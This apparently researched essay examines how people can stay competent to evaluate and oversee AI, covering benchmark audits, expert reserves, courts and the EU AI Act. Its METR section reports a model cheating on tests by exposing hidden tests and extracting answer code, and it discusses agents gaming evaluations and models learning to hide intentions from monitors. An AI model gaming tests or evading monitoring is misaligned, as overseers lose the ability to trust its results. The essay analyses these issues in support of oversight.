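According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, an outside group that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro over another problem, which was that some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes.

The FrontierMath review is better evidence for delegation. Epoch AI reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had suggested that about 1 in 20 contained errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists changes to more than 40 percent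 of the problems. Experts working without AI had missed most of these errors, so an evaluator who refused AI's help would probably do worse. Epoch still needed people who could judge whether a flag was valid.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task the model slipped code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

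The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, which is its usual rule, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Even the lowest estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer.

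An AI could have calculated all three figures, but choosing between them depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about an AI escaping its controls might treat a successful exploit as a sign of ability. METR's evaluators distrusted their own test and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research.

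The evaluators also had to interpret the model's misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. Finding little misbehavior could therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on how the company had trained and monitored the model.

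### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could exercise this kind of judgment in research. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days per question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

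The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few ways to detect a certain kind of change in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Its grader, who had spent months on the question, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

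AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults, but they listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. The study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good paper, because both papers were bad.

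Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Narayanan co-wrote the study, and the team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, but newer models might do better.

Human reviewers aren't very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues report that when two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The verdicts in this study are credible because the graders knew the questions unusually well. An ordinary reviewer with a few hours might have missed the same flaws.

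### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Their agents, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in documents. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tested many training methods.

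The agents made progress on all ten, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark they had never seen. Petri's audits also showed improvement in almost every case. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

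The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people tried, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a person's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so human guidance on methods seems to have added little.

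People contributed more by defining success. They chose the ten behaviors, the benchmarks and the scoring rule. For each benchmark, the rule calculates:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27 percent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by ignoring a difficult test. When the researchers had agents improve a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize, so the choice of measures was important to the success.

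A Claude monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, and no flagged attempt became a reported result. However, Claude was checking Claude, so the count includes only cases that Claude could recognize. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to score well could manipulate the evaluation. They also note that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

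The two studies are compatible. The same model did well when people told it what to improve and how to measure the improvement, but badly when it had to judge for itself whether its research was good.

### Evaluators outside the laboratories

The number of people outside AI companies who could do this work is uncertain and depends on the task. Many software engineers could learn to spot a faulty test, although the audit of SWE-bench Verified alone took at least 828 individual reviews. Far fewer people can grade research mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians meeting at Harvard for two days to grade AI's answers. Only a handful of people may know enough to judge an answer to an open research question. The scarcest skill outside AI companies is probably training the largest models, because so few organizations can afford to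 do it.

Some outside evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, though Epoch withholds some, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

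Evaluators need practice to stay proficient, and the faulty benchmarks could provide some. Before seeing what the AI flagged, a trainee could look for errors in a mix of sound problems and ones that later needed correction. The order matters because, as Gan and Gan report, even experts miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag, and training has not prevented this. Evaluators could also train small models and try to cheat on their own tests. Each training run in the experiment by Chen and colleagues took about half an hour on one chip, so universities and government institutes could afford such practice.

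Testing a finished model from outside has limits even for skilled evaluators. METR says that only deep access to a company's internal systems could show whether training had taught a model to evade monitoring. Outside evaluators embedded in a laboratory would need to know:

- how the company trained the model, including whether it penalized suspicious statements in the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its intentions;
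- how the company monitors its models, what incidents it has found and what its monitors could miss;
- how the test software works, so that they can find ways for a model to reach the hidden answers;
- which pieces of safety evidence depend on the same assumption.

This resembles the knowledge that nuclear regulators expect of an intelligent customer. The evaluators should be able to rerun important tests and recognize when the company's evidence is too weak, even if they couldn't build a leading model themselves.

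### Will evaluation remain a human skill?

Narayanan expects evaluation to take up more of people's time as AI improves. AI does best at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and building AI systems involves many of them. He compares the change to the move from rowing boats to ships with engines. Engines took over the physical work, but deciding where to go and how to get there became a set of specialized jobs. He suggests that perhaps half of a machine-learning conference should be about evaluation, though he admits the figure is a guess. He also opposes automating peer review, because AI systems would then control the direction of research.

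The FrontierMath review weakens the broad version of this claim, since AI helped find errors that expert reviewers had missed. Evaluation includes many tasks whose results can be checked, and AI will probably take over more of them. Narayanan's argument is stronger when applied to decisions about what AI should be good at and how much risk is acceptable. People would still have reason to make those decisions themselves even if AI could better predict the consequences.

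But evaluators, like doctors and programmers, may need to do some of the routine work to develop that judgment. Narayanan tries to master a task before using AI for it, because he finds he otherwise loses what little skill he had. An institute that audits benchmarks with AI could follow the same rule by having new staff audit a few without it first.

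## A small reserve of experts or widespread skill

For some skills, an expert reserve may be enough: a small group that stays proficient while most people stop practicing. A country might need only a few dozen people who can audit AI benchmarks unaided, because everyone can use their findings. Other skills require broad competence, a useful level of skill across much of a profession or population. Emergency airway care is an example, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait for a specialist from another city.

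### The Strategic Human Capacity Reserve

The ICML paper *Position* proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve to help society keep power over critical systems, but leaves threat modeling, skill measurement and policy to later research. Research on any of these could change who belongs in the reserve.

Threat modeling means working out what could go wrong and who or what might cause it. If the threat is a week without AI, the reserve needs people who can run plants by hand with whatever tools still work. If the threat is an AI system that resists its operators, the reserve's members need a way to stop or replace it without help from similar systems, and they probably shouldn't have been trained by it.

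Skill is harder to measure when new systems replace old ones, because an engineer could pass every test of 2026 skills and still be unable to control a later system. For some members of the reserve, the right test may be whether they can shut the system down and run a cruder one in its place.

Policymakers have to decide who pays to maintain human skill. Skilled workers can leave, and in the model by Singh and colleagues, one firm may invest in skill while a rival recruits from the same pool of workers. Firms also don't bear all the harm from their mistakes. In Gan and Gan's illustration, if the organization with the medium checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, it detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. A reserve that protects the public therefore probably needs public money or a legal duty.

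*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly proposes a "strategic human capital reserve", in which governments would pay for realistic simulators to keep experts sharp in fields such as cybersecurity, emergency response and running infrastructure. The main risk it identifies is that AI will take over the junior work through which people become experts. It argues that preserving old skills isn't enough and that everyone should have the means to work well with AI.

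A presidential memorandum directs the US government to create a different kind of reserve, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends a similar corps of experts who already have clearance and can start work in a crisis. These experts could help a government understand an AI incident, but they may use AI every day, and neither plan, as described, requires them to stay able to work without it.

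### The case for each

The best argument for a small reserve is that some skills take years of difficult practice to master. If suitable cases are rare, dividing them among thousands of people would give nobody enough practice. American nuclear weapons designers are in effect such a reserve.

A reserve also takes less total training time. Giving 300 people 200 hours of practice a year takes 60,000 hours. Giving a million people two hours each takes 2 million, and they would still not learn much.

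A small reserve is also easier to test. Gan and Gan calculate that, in a test with 100 faulty cases, using 400 clean cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error of the detection score d′ from about 0.25 to 0.16. A reserve could give every member a test that long, but a profession of 100,000 could probably test only a sample.

The first argument for broad competence is that an emergency may require many competent people. *Over reliant and underprepared* (2026) examines how firefighters, police officers, ambulance crews and emergency dispatchers would cope with a technical failure. One participant wanted a book of procedures that staff could "pull off the wall". Participants disagreed about how much such planning helps, but agreed that many frontline staff were not ready to switch quickly to working without their usual technology. Even if a few planners write the procedures, every dispatcher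 on duty has to be able to follow them within minutes.

Widespread skill also survives local losses. If a country keeps its experts in one center, a flood or a broken telephone network could cut them off from everyone who needs them. A reserve also needs a pool of people to recruit from. *The generative paradox* hypothesizes that if established experts make the important decisions while beginners only inspect finished AI work, fewer people will get the chance to become experts, though this still needs testing over time.

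Finally, people outside the reserve need to be able to judge it. If only 300 people understand a system and they all say it is safe, a legislature has no good way to question them. Journalists, officials and people in related professions need to know enough to ask for evidence and notice a poor answer, though the public doesn't need to match the experts' skill. This fits the view in *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* that communities should keep the skills that democratic decisions depend on.

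### Staffing a reserve of 300

A reserve of constant size must replace the people who leave:

qualified recruits needed each year = size of the reserve ÷ average career in years

Maintaining a reserve of 300 experts with 30-year careers requires 10 replacements a year. If half of trainees finish, 20 must start each year. That number rises quickly if people leave early or the training is hard.

| Average career | Share of trainees who finish | Qualified recruits a year | Trainees starting each year |
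|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Half | 10 | 20 |
| 30 years | A quarter | 10 | 40 |
| 15 years | Half | 20 | 40 |
| 15 years | A quarter | 20 | 80 |

Suppose training takes five years and trainees who drop out leave halfway through on average. In the first case, the reserve would have about 75 trainees at any time. If each expert needs 40 days of unaided work a year and each trainee needs 150, together they need about 23,000 days, almost half of them for trainees. That is roughly what 105 full-time employees work in a year.

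To supply this work, either an employer must hold real tasks back from AI and accept that they may take longer or be done worse, or somebody must build a simulator and keep it up to date. A reserve that budgets only for salaries could list 300 people when far fewer could do the job.

A reserve can also be thinner than it looks from the total. If 300 experts are divided evenly among 12 specialties, each specialty has 25 and gains fewer than one recruit a year. If a fifth are ill or unreachable in an emergency and the rest work in three shifts, each specialty has only six or seven on duty at a time. That may be enough to advise a government, but not to visit 20 failed waterworks.

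The reserve also shouldn't hire all 300 in its first year, because many of them would then retire together. If nobody outside the reserve practices the skill, it has to pick its 20 trainees without having seen any of them try the work.

### The Navy and the stars

The US Navy has had to decide how many people should keep the old skill of celestial navigation as a backup to the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS). A sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. With the exact time and a set of tables, each measurement gives a line on the chart, and the ship is where two or more lines cross. GPS is much easier, and HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* says that it can fix a position within yards, while even a skilled celestial navigator may be off by several miles.

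The Navy began phasing out sextants and paper charts in 2000, according to Michigan Public (2016). Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed Navy training, said that young officers had to learn a complex electronic navigation system instead and that "we don't have infinite training time available".

The U.S. Navy brought back training in celestial navigation largely because of the threat of cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006, then resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011. The Naval Academy began teaching the subject again in the summer of 2015. The newspaper says the Academy had dropped its course in the late 1990s, while the U.S. Navy gives the year as 2006.

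Students do not all learn celestial navigation to the same depth. The Academy added three hours on its principles to a course that all third-year students take. Ocean Navigator contrasts this with the 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice at the Navy's surface warfare school in Newport, Rhode Island. The three hours given to each of about 1,000 students would be enough, in total, to give about 115 people 26 hours each. Three hours can show future officers that the method exists and why it works, but are unlikely to teach them to find a ship's position at sea.

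Prospective navigators now get far more training. DVIDS's *Steering the Fleet* describes a course at Newport that includes celestial navigation and grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. The Navy also trains senior enlisted sailors as assistant navigators, partly because the navigator on a smaller ship may be a fairly junior officer. Crews must practice celestial navigation whenever they cross the open ocean, so students can use the skill after the course.

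Students at Newport work on paper before they move to electronic systems. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the course, says this lets them look at a display later and say "that doesn't look right". An enemy can jam GPS, which is obvious to the crew, or send false signals that show the ship in the wrong place. Star sights can serve as a fallback if GPS is lost and as a check on the position it gives.

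In 2022 the assault ship USS Essex sailed 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego without electrical navigation tools. SlashGear's *No Radar Or GPS* reports that, after some initial learning, it stayed within one nautical mile of its intended position for most of the five days. The voyage shows that a modern warship can still be navigated this way, but because it was a planned exercise, it doesn't show how well an ordinary ship would do if GPS failed without warning.

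The Navy can manage with a few people per ship who are skilled in celestial navigation, because one accurate position fix serves the whole crew. They have to be on board because a navigator ashore can't measure a star's angle above the horizon as seen from a ship in the Pacific.

### Food needs many hands

Farming is different because much of the work has to happen in every field. One agronomist can advise a thousand farms, but each farm still needs its own people to do the weeding. Cuba had to find more farm workers after 1990, when its trade with the Soviet bloc collapsed. Its large state farms had depended on imported fuel, fertilizer, pesticides and animal feed, and by 1993 total imports had fallen by about three-quarters.

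The sugar harvest dropped from about 8 million tonnes in 1990 to a little over 4 million in 1993. In a 2007 study of the crisis and public health, Manuel Franco and co-authors estimated that average daily energy intake fell from roughly 2,900 calories to 1,860 between 1988 and 1993. About 50,000 people developed a nerve disease, often affecting their sight, that doctors linked largely to poor diet.

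Cubans replaced some of the missing machines and chemicals with labor and older methods. The number of working oxen more than doubled during the 1990s, and farmers who had never stopped using them helped teach the others. More than 200 small centers produced insects and fungi to control pests. City residents grew vegetables on vacant land, and by the 2000s urban farming employed over 300,000 people, according to official figures. According to data compiled by the agronomists Miguel Altieri and Fernando Funes-Monzote, vegetable output fell by about two-thirds between 1988 and 1994 but was well above its 1988 level by 2007.

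Cuba relearned a good deal, but too slowly to prevent years of hunger. A country can go without new food for about as long as its stores and imports last. A small reserve of experts could have shortened the delay by teaching people to drive oxen or make compost, but there would have been too few of them to do the plowing.

The comparison with AI has limits. Cuba mainly lost fuel and chemicals, and its farmers would have needed oxen less if diesel had kept arriving. A failure of farm software would leave the fuel and fertilizer in place, so a country might need only people who can drive a tractor and judge when to plant. Better incentives also explain some of Cuba's recovery, since it broke up many state farms into cooperatives in 1993 and reopened farmers' markets in 1994. Cuba can also grow vegetables all year, which Finland can't, and it kept importing staples such as wheat.

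Cuba also still had small private farms where people used the old methods. Those farmers served as an unofficial reserve. A country whose farms had all automated a generation earlier would have to look to museums and other countries for teachers.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

People who learn for themselves can also add to what everyone else knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how relying on AI affects this shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Learning produces both. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and may also post an explanation that helps others.

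AI gives people advice about their own case, so they put less effort into learning. Each person's choice is sensible, because one person adds very little to general knowledge. But if everyone makes the same choice, general knowledge shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people turned to AI.

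The model measures general knowledge by how precisely people can estimate a changing state of the world:

next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (current knowledge + new learning) + drift)

Drift is the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date. Suppose current knowledge is 5, learning adds 5 each period and drift is 0.1. Knowledge rises to 10 with learning, and drift then reduces it to 1 ÷ (1/10 + 0.1), which is 5 again. If AI halves new learning to 2.5, knowledge settles at about 3.9. In the full model it falls further, because people have less reason to study their own case when they have less general knowledge to apply to it.

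Whether the decline can become a trap depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for effort. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1 percent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4 percent. When knowledge is already scarce and falls to a tenth of its level, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a hundredth. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only to a tenth, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to a thousandth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero.

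Even above 4, knowledge collapses only if it starts below a certain level or the accuracy of the AI's advice passes a threshold. Below 4 there is no trap, but more accurate advice still reduces shared knowledge. Past some point, more accurate advice also leaves people worse off overall, if how much they initially know about their own case meets a technical condition.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) objects that the result depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured. Kallel also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 support this second objection, at least for results that people can verify and use. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-generated data in an extension of the model. If such data can't fully replace human learning, the same forces operate, but some general knowledge survives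 even when people stop contributing.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticizes the model for treating every generation as identical people who never overlap with the next, and argues that including the older generation would change the results about stability. Cuba's ox drivers suggest why this matters, since a minority who had kept an old skill could teach it to people who had never needed it.

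The equation can also be used to estimate roughly what a reserve could do. Suppose everyone else stops learning, and a reserve supplies a fiftieth of the original learning regardless of the reward. In the example above, learning then adds 0.1 each period instead of 5, and knowledge settles at about 0.95, almost a fifth of its former level. The reserve prevents collapse but doesn't come close to replacing everyone's contribution. This calculation treats an hour of anyone's learning as equally useful, so it may underrate dedicated experts, or overrate them if most new knowledge comes from unusual cases that only a large number of practitioners would meet.

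One remedy is to set training standards, such as the minimum years of medical training that Acemoglu and colleagues note guarantee some effort. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes a much harsher policy, in which a government temporarily halts agentic AI and then permanently caps its accuracy. Kallel considers this policy politically infeasible and prefers better ways to pool knowledge that people have validated. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off, so it is easier to defend than deliberately making AI's advice worse.

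### Basic skill for many and depth for few

The Nordic countries combine widespread preparation with specialist reserves. Sweden's government sends households a booklet on what to do in a crisis or war, and asks people to be able to manage for a week without outside help. Finland asks for three days. Finland also trains most young men as conscripts and has a military reserve of roughly 900,000 in a population of 5.6 million. In 2024 Sweden began reactivating civil duty, which lets the state call up people with relevant training to support emergency services and the electricity supply.

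These programs were a response to war and natural disasters, but their design would also suit some failures of AI. Suppose 1,000 waterworks lose their control software and a reserve of 300 experts works in pairs, with each pair taking two days to restore a plant. The 150 pairs would need seven rounds, or 14 days, which is too slow for households with a week's water. If local operators can restore 600 plants themselves, the experts can finish the other 400 in three rounds, or six days, before the water runs out. Without the reserve, nobody could restart those 400 plants.

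To check that people are prepared, a government could inspect a sample of homes and run unannounced drills at a sample of plants. A booklet doesn't prove that households have stored the water, and three hours of lectures don't prove that an officer can navigate. The experts could follow practice and testing rules like those for reactor operators, as Gan and Gan propose. Neither the public nor the experts need training for a function that can safely stop for a month.

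The local operators may be the hardest part of this design to sustain. Governments can print booklets and fund a reserve, but employers control most of the daily work from which operators learn. Singh and colleagues mention that the oil company Shell requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. A modest rule like that takes a few minutes per task, and employers could check whether it is enough by occasionally asking the same employees to finish the job without AI.

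## Courts and the EU AI Act: being competent and being in charge

A country could train its expert reserve and local operators well and still let AI decide everything. Competence is the ability to do or judge a piece of work, while authority is the final say over it. People who want to keep a human "in the loop" often make sure that person has authority but assume they are competent.

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose an AI system recommends jail. The table shows the four possible combinations.

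| | Has the final say | Does not have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Can assess the recommendation | A judge who knows what the system leaves out and releases the defendant when it is wrong | A court statistician who shows that the system exaggerates the risk, in a report nobody has to heed |
| Cannot assess it | A judge who signs the order because she can't tell whether it is right | A clerk who enters the system's decision in the record |

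The Livermore reviewers who could not stop production of the refurbished B61 bomb were in the statistician's position.

Giving authority to people without expertise can be reasonable. Jurors decide whether someone goes to prison, and most know little about law or forensic science. But they hear trained lawyers on both sides attack each other's evidence. If both sides relied on the same AI, the jurors might never hear about its mistakes.

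### What courts reserve for judges

Many American courts have used computerized risk scores for years. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, uses nine factors to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools and found that most are simple statistical formulas. They identified only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning.

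Judges have also begun to use language models. In a 2025 tax case, the British tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize documents. He said he had checked the summaries and the decision was his own.

That fits the official guidance for judges in England and Wales, which accepts AI for summarizing but advises against using it for research that a judge can't verify independently. Interim guidance for American federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. China's Supreme People's Court has promoted AI in courts, but said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges in making rulings. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble says the final decision must remain human.

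These rules depend on judges still being able to find facts, read precedent (earlier rulings that bind or guide a court) and give reasons. An AI summary of a 2,000-page file could be accurate in every sentence and still omit a crucial letter, so a judge has to know the case well enough to notice the omission. Reading precedent means deciding whether an old ruling covers new facts. Reasons let the losing side appeal and help a higher court find any mistakes. If a judge accepts an AI's conclusion and has it write the reasons too, the higher court may be examining an argument that no judge ever worked through.

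### Invented citations

Lawyers have repeatedly failed to check AI's legal research. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such incidents worldwide, which listed more than 500 by the end of 2025.

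Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, each withdrew a ruling that contained serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in the other Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Nothing suggests that either judge lacked the competence to find the errors, but neither used it before exercising his authority to issue the ruling.

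It takes training to notice that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for, or that an AI has left out a later ruling that went the other way. Invented citations are easier to catch, so they are a weak argument for preserving legal skill. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and software can check every citation in a brief. Lawyers learn to spot the harder errors through years of research and drafting, and many judges start out as lawyers. If AI does that work for beginners, the legal profession could face the never-skilling that medical schools fear, and the problem could reach the bench a generation later.

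### Do human overseers improve decisions?

Having a skilled person make the final decision sounds safer than leaving it to a machine, but the evidence is mixed.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an influential study by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors that compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 percent risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

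The first randomized trial in a real court, covering 1,891 cases, was less favorable to the algorithm. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, followed it 70 percent of the time, and their error rates were not significantly different from those in cases without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse. A human can therefore outperform one algorithm and do worse than another, so a court would have to test the one it uses.

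Judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm. In a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and co-authors, a subset did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seem to have made good use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct. All the judges had the same authority to override, but using it improved decisions only when the judge was skilled enough.

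Laws rarely make that distinction. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone approve each decision. Fourteen stress human discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it.

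Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe. Vendors and agencies can then blame the person who approved the decision. In his examples, people both trust algorithms too much and override them when they shouldn't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually for the worse. However, staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, which is some evidence against Green's view.

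He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. An agency that plans to have a judge review the algorithm's output, for example, would have to prove that this review works. He doesn't conclude that governments should leave decisions to algorithms.

### When the human is the weaker partner

Reviews of many experiments suggest when a human partner helps. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 percent of people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person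 or the AI.

That second comparison is hard to win. An employer doesn't always know in advance which partner will do better, and picking the better one afterwards rewards luck as well as ability. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only limited human checking. But the result matches an earlier review by the same researchers, which covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a gap of 0.23.

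According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the earlier review also found that when the human was better than the AI, the two together beat the human alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse by 0.54. As people lose skills and AI improves, the AI will tend to be the better one in more of the work. A rule that gives a human the final say could therefore improve decisions today and make them worse in ten years.

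These averages aren't enough to decide whether to keep an overseer. Suppose that in every thousand decisions she wrongly overrides ten good ones, which costs $1,000 each time, but prevents one disaster that would have cost $1 million. She makes the system less accurate but is still well worth employing. An experiment that measures average scores could miss her value, but an employer would need evidence that she can catch the disaster.

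Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that other differences between the experiments may explain this. If the finding is right, a court might do better to have AI search for precedents while a judge hears the witnesses than to have a judge approve complete rulings written by AI.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that provides a high-risk system and the organization that uses it, which it calls the deployer. Article 14 mostly concerns design. In the version at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, systems must let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

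- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or override that output;
- stop the system.

*Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

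Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This is better than most of the policies Green examined because it names competence and authority separately.

These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

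Neither article sets out how overseers should stay competent. Gan and Gan point out that the act doesn't specify how people maintain their ability when AI does the routine work, or how anyone checks that they could still do the work if the AI were unavailable. A bank could appoint an excellent credit officer in December 2027, let her approve AI decisions for ten years, and never test her again. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources (activemind.legal, *Article 26*).

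It is also unclear how an inspector would judge compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often present an organizational chart as evidence. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person would notice a bad decision.

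A possible remedy is to require recent practice and an annual test, as the nuclear rules described earlier do. But a government that tests judges could use the results to remove the ones it dislikes, so courts would probably have to run the tests themselves. Judges could decide a sample of cases before seeing the AI's advice, and senior judges could then compare the decisions with the advice without knowing which was which.

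### Able but no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose influence even if everyone kept their skills. The argument starts from the fact that people influence institutions both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An employer listens to a union partly because the factory would stop without the union's members.

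If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. This can happen without anyone seizing power, since each company or government that replaces people may only be trying to keep up with its rivals. The effects can reinforce each other, because those who profit from AI can use the money to shape politics and culture. People might keep the vote and their legal rights but have little influence over what happens.

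On this view, skill gives bargaining power only if somebody needs that skill. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $1,000 a day to a company and the best alternative to her is worth $200. If she refuses to work, the company loses $800 a day. If AI raises the value of the alternative to $950, the company loses only $50 a day, even though she is as skilled as before.

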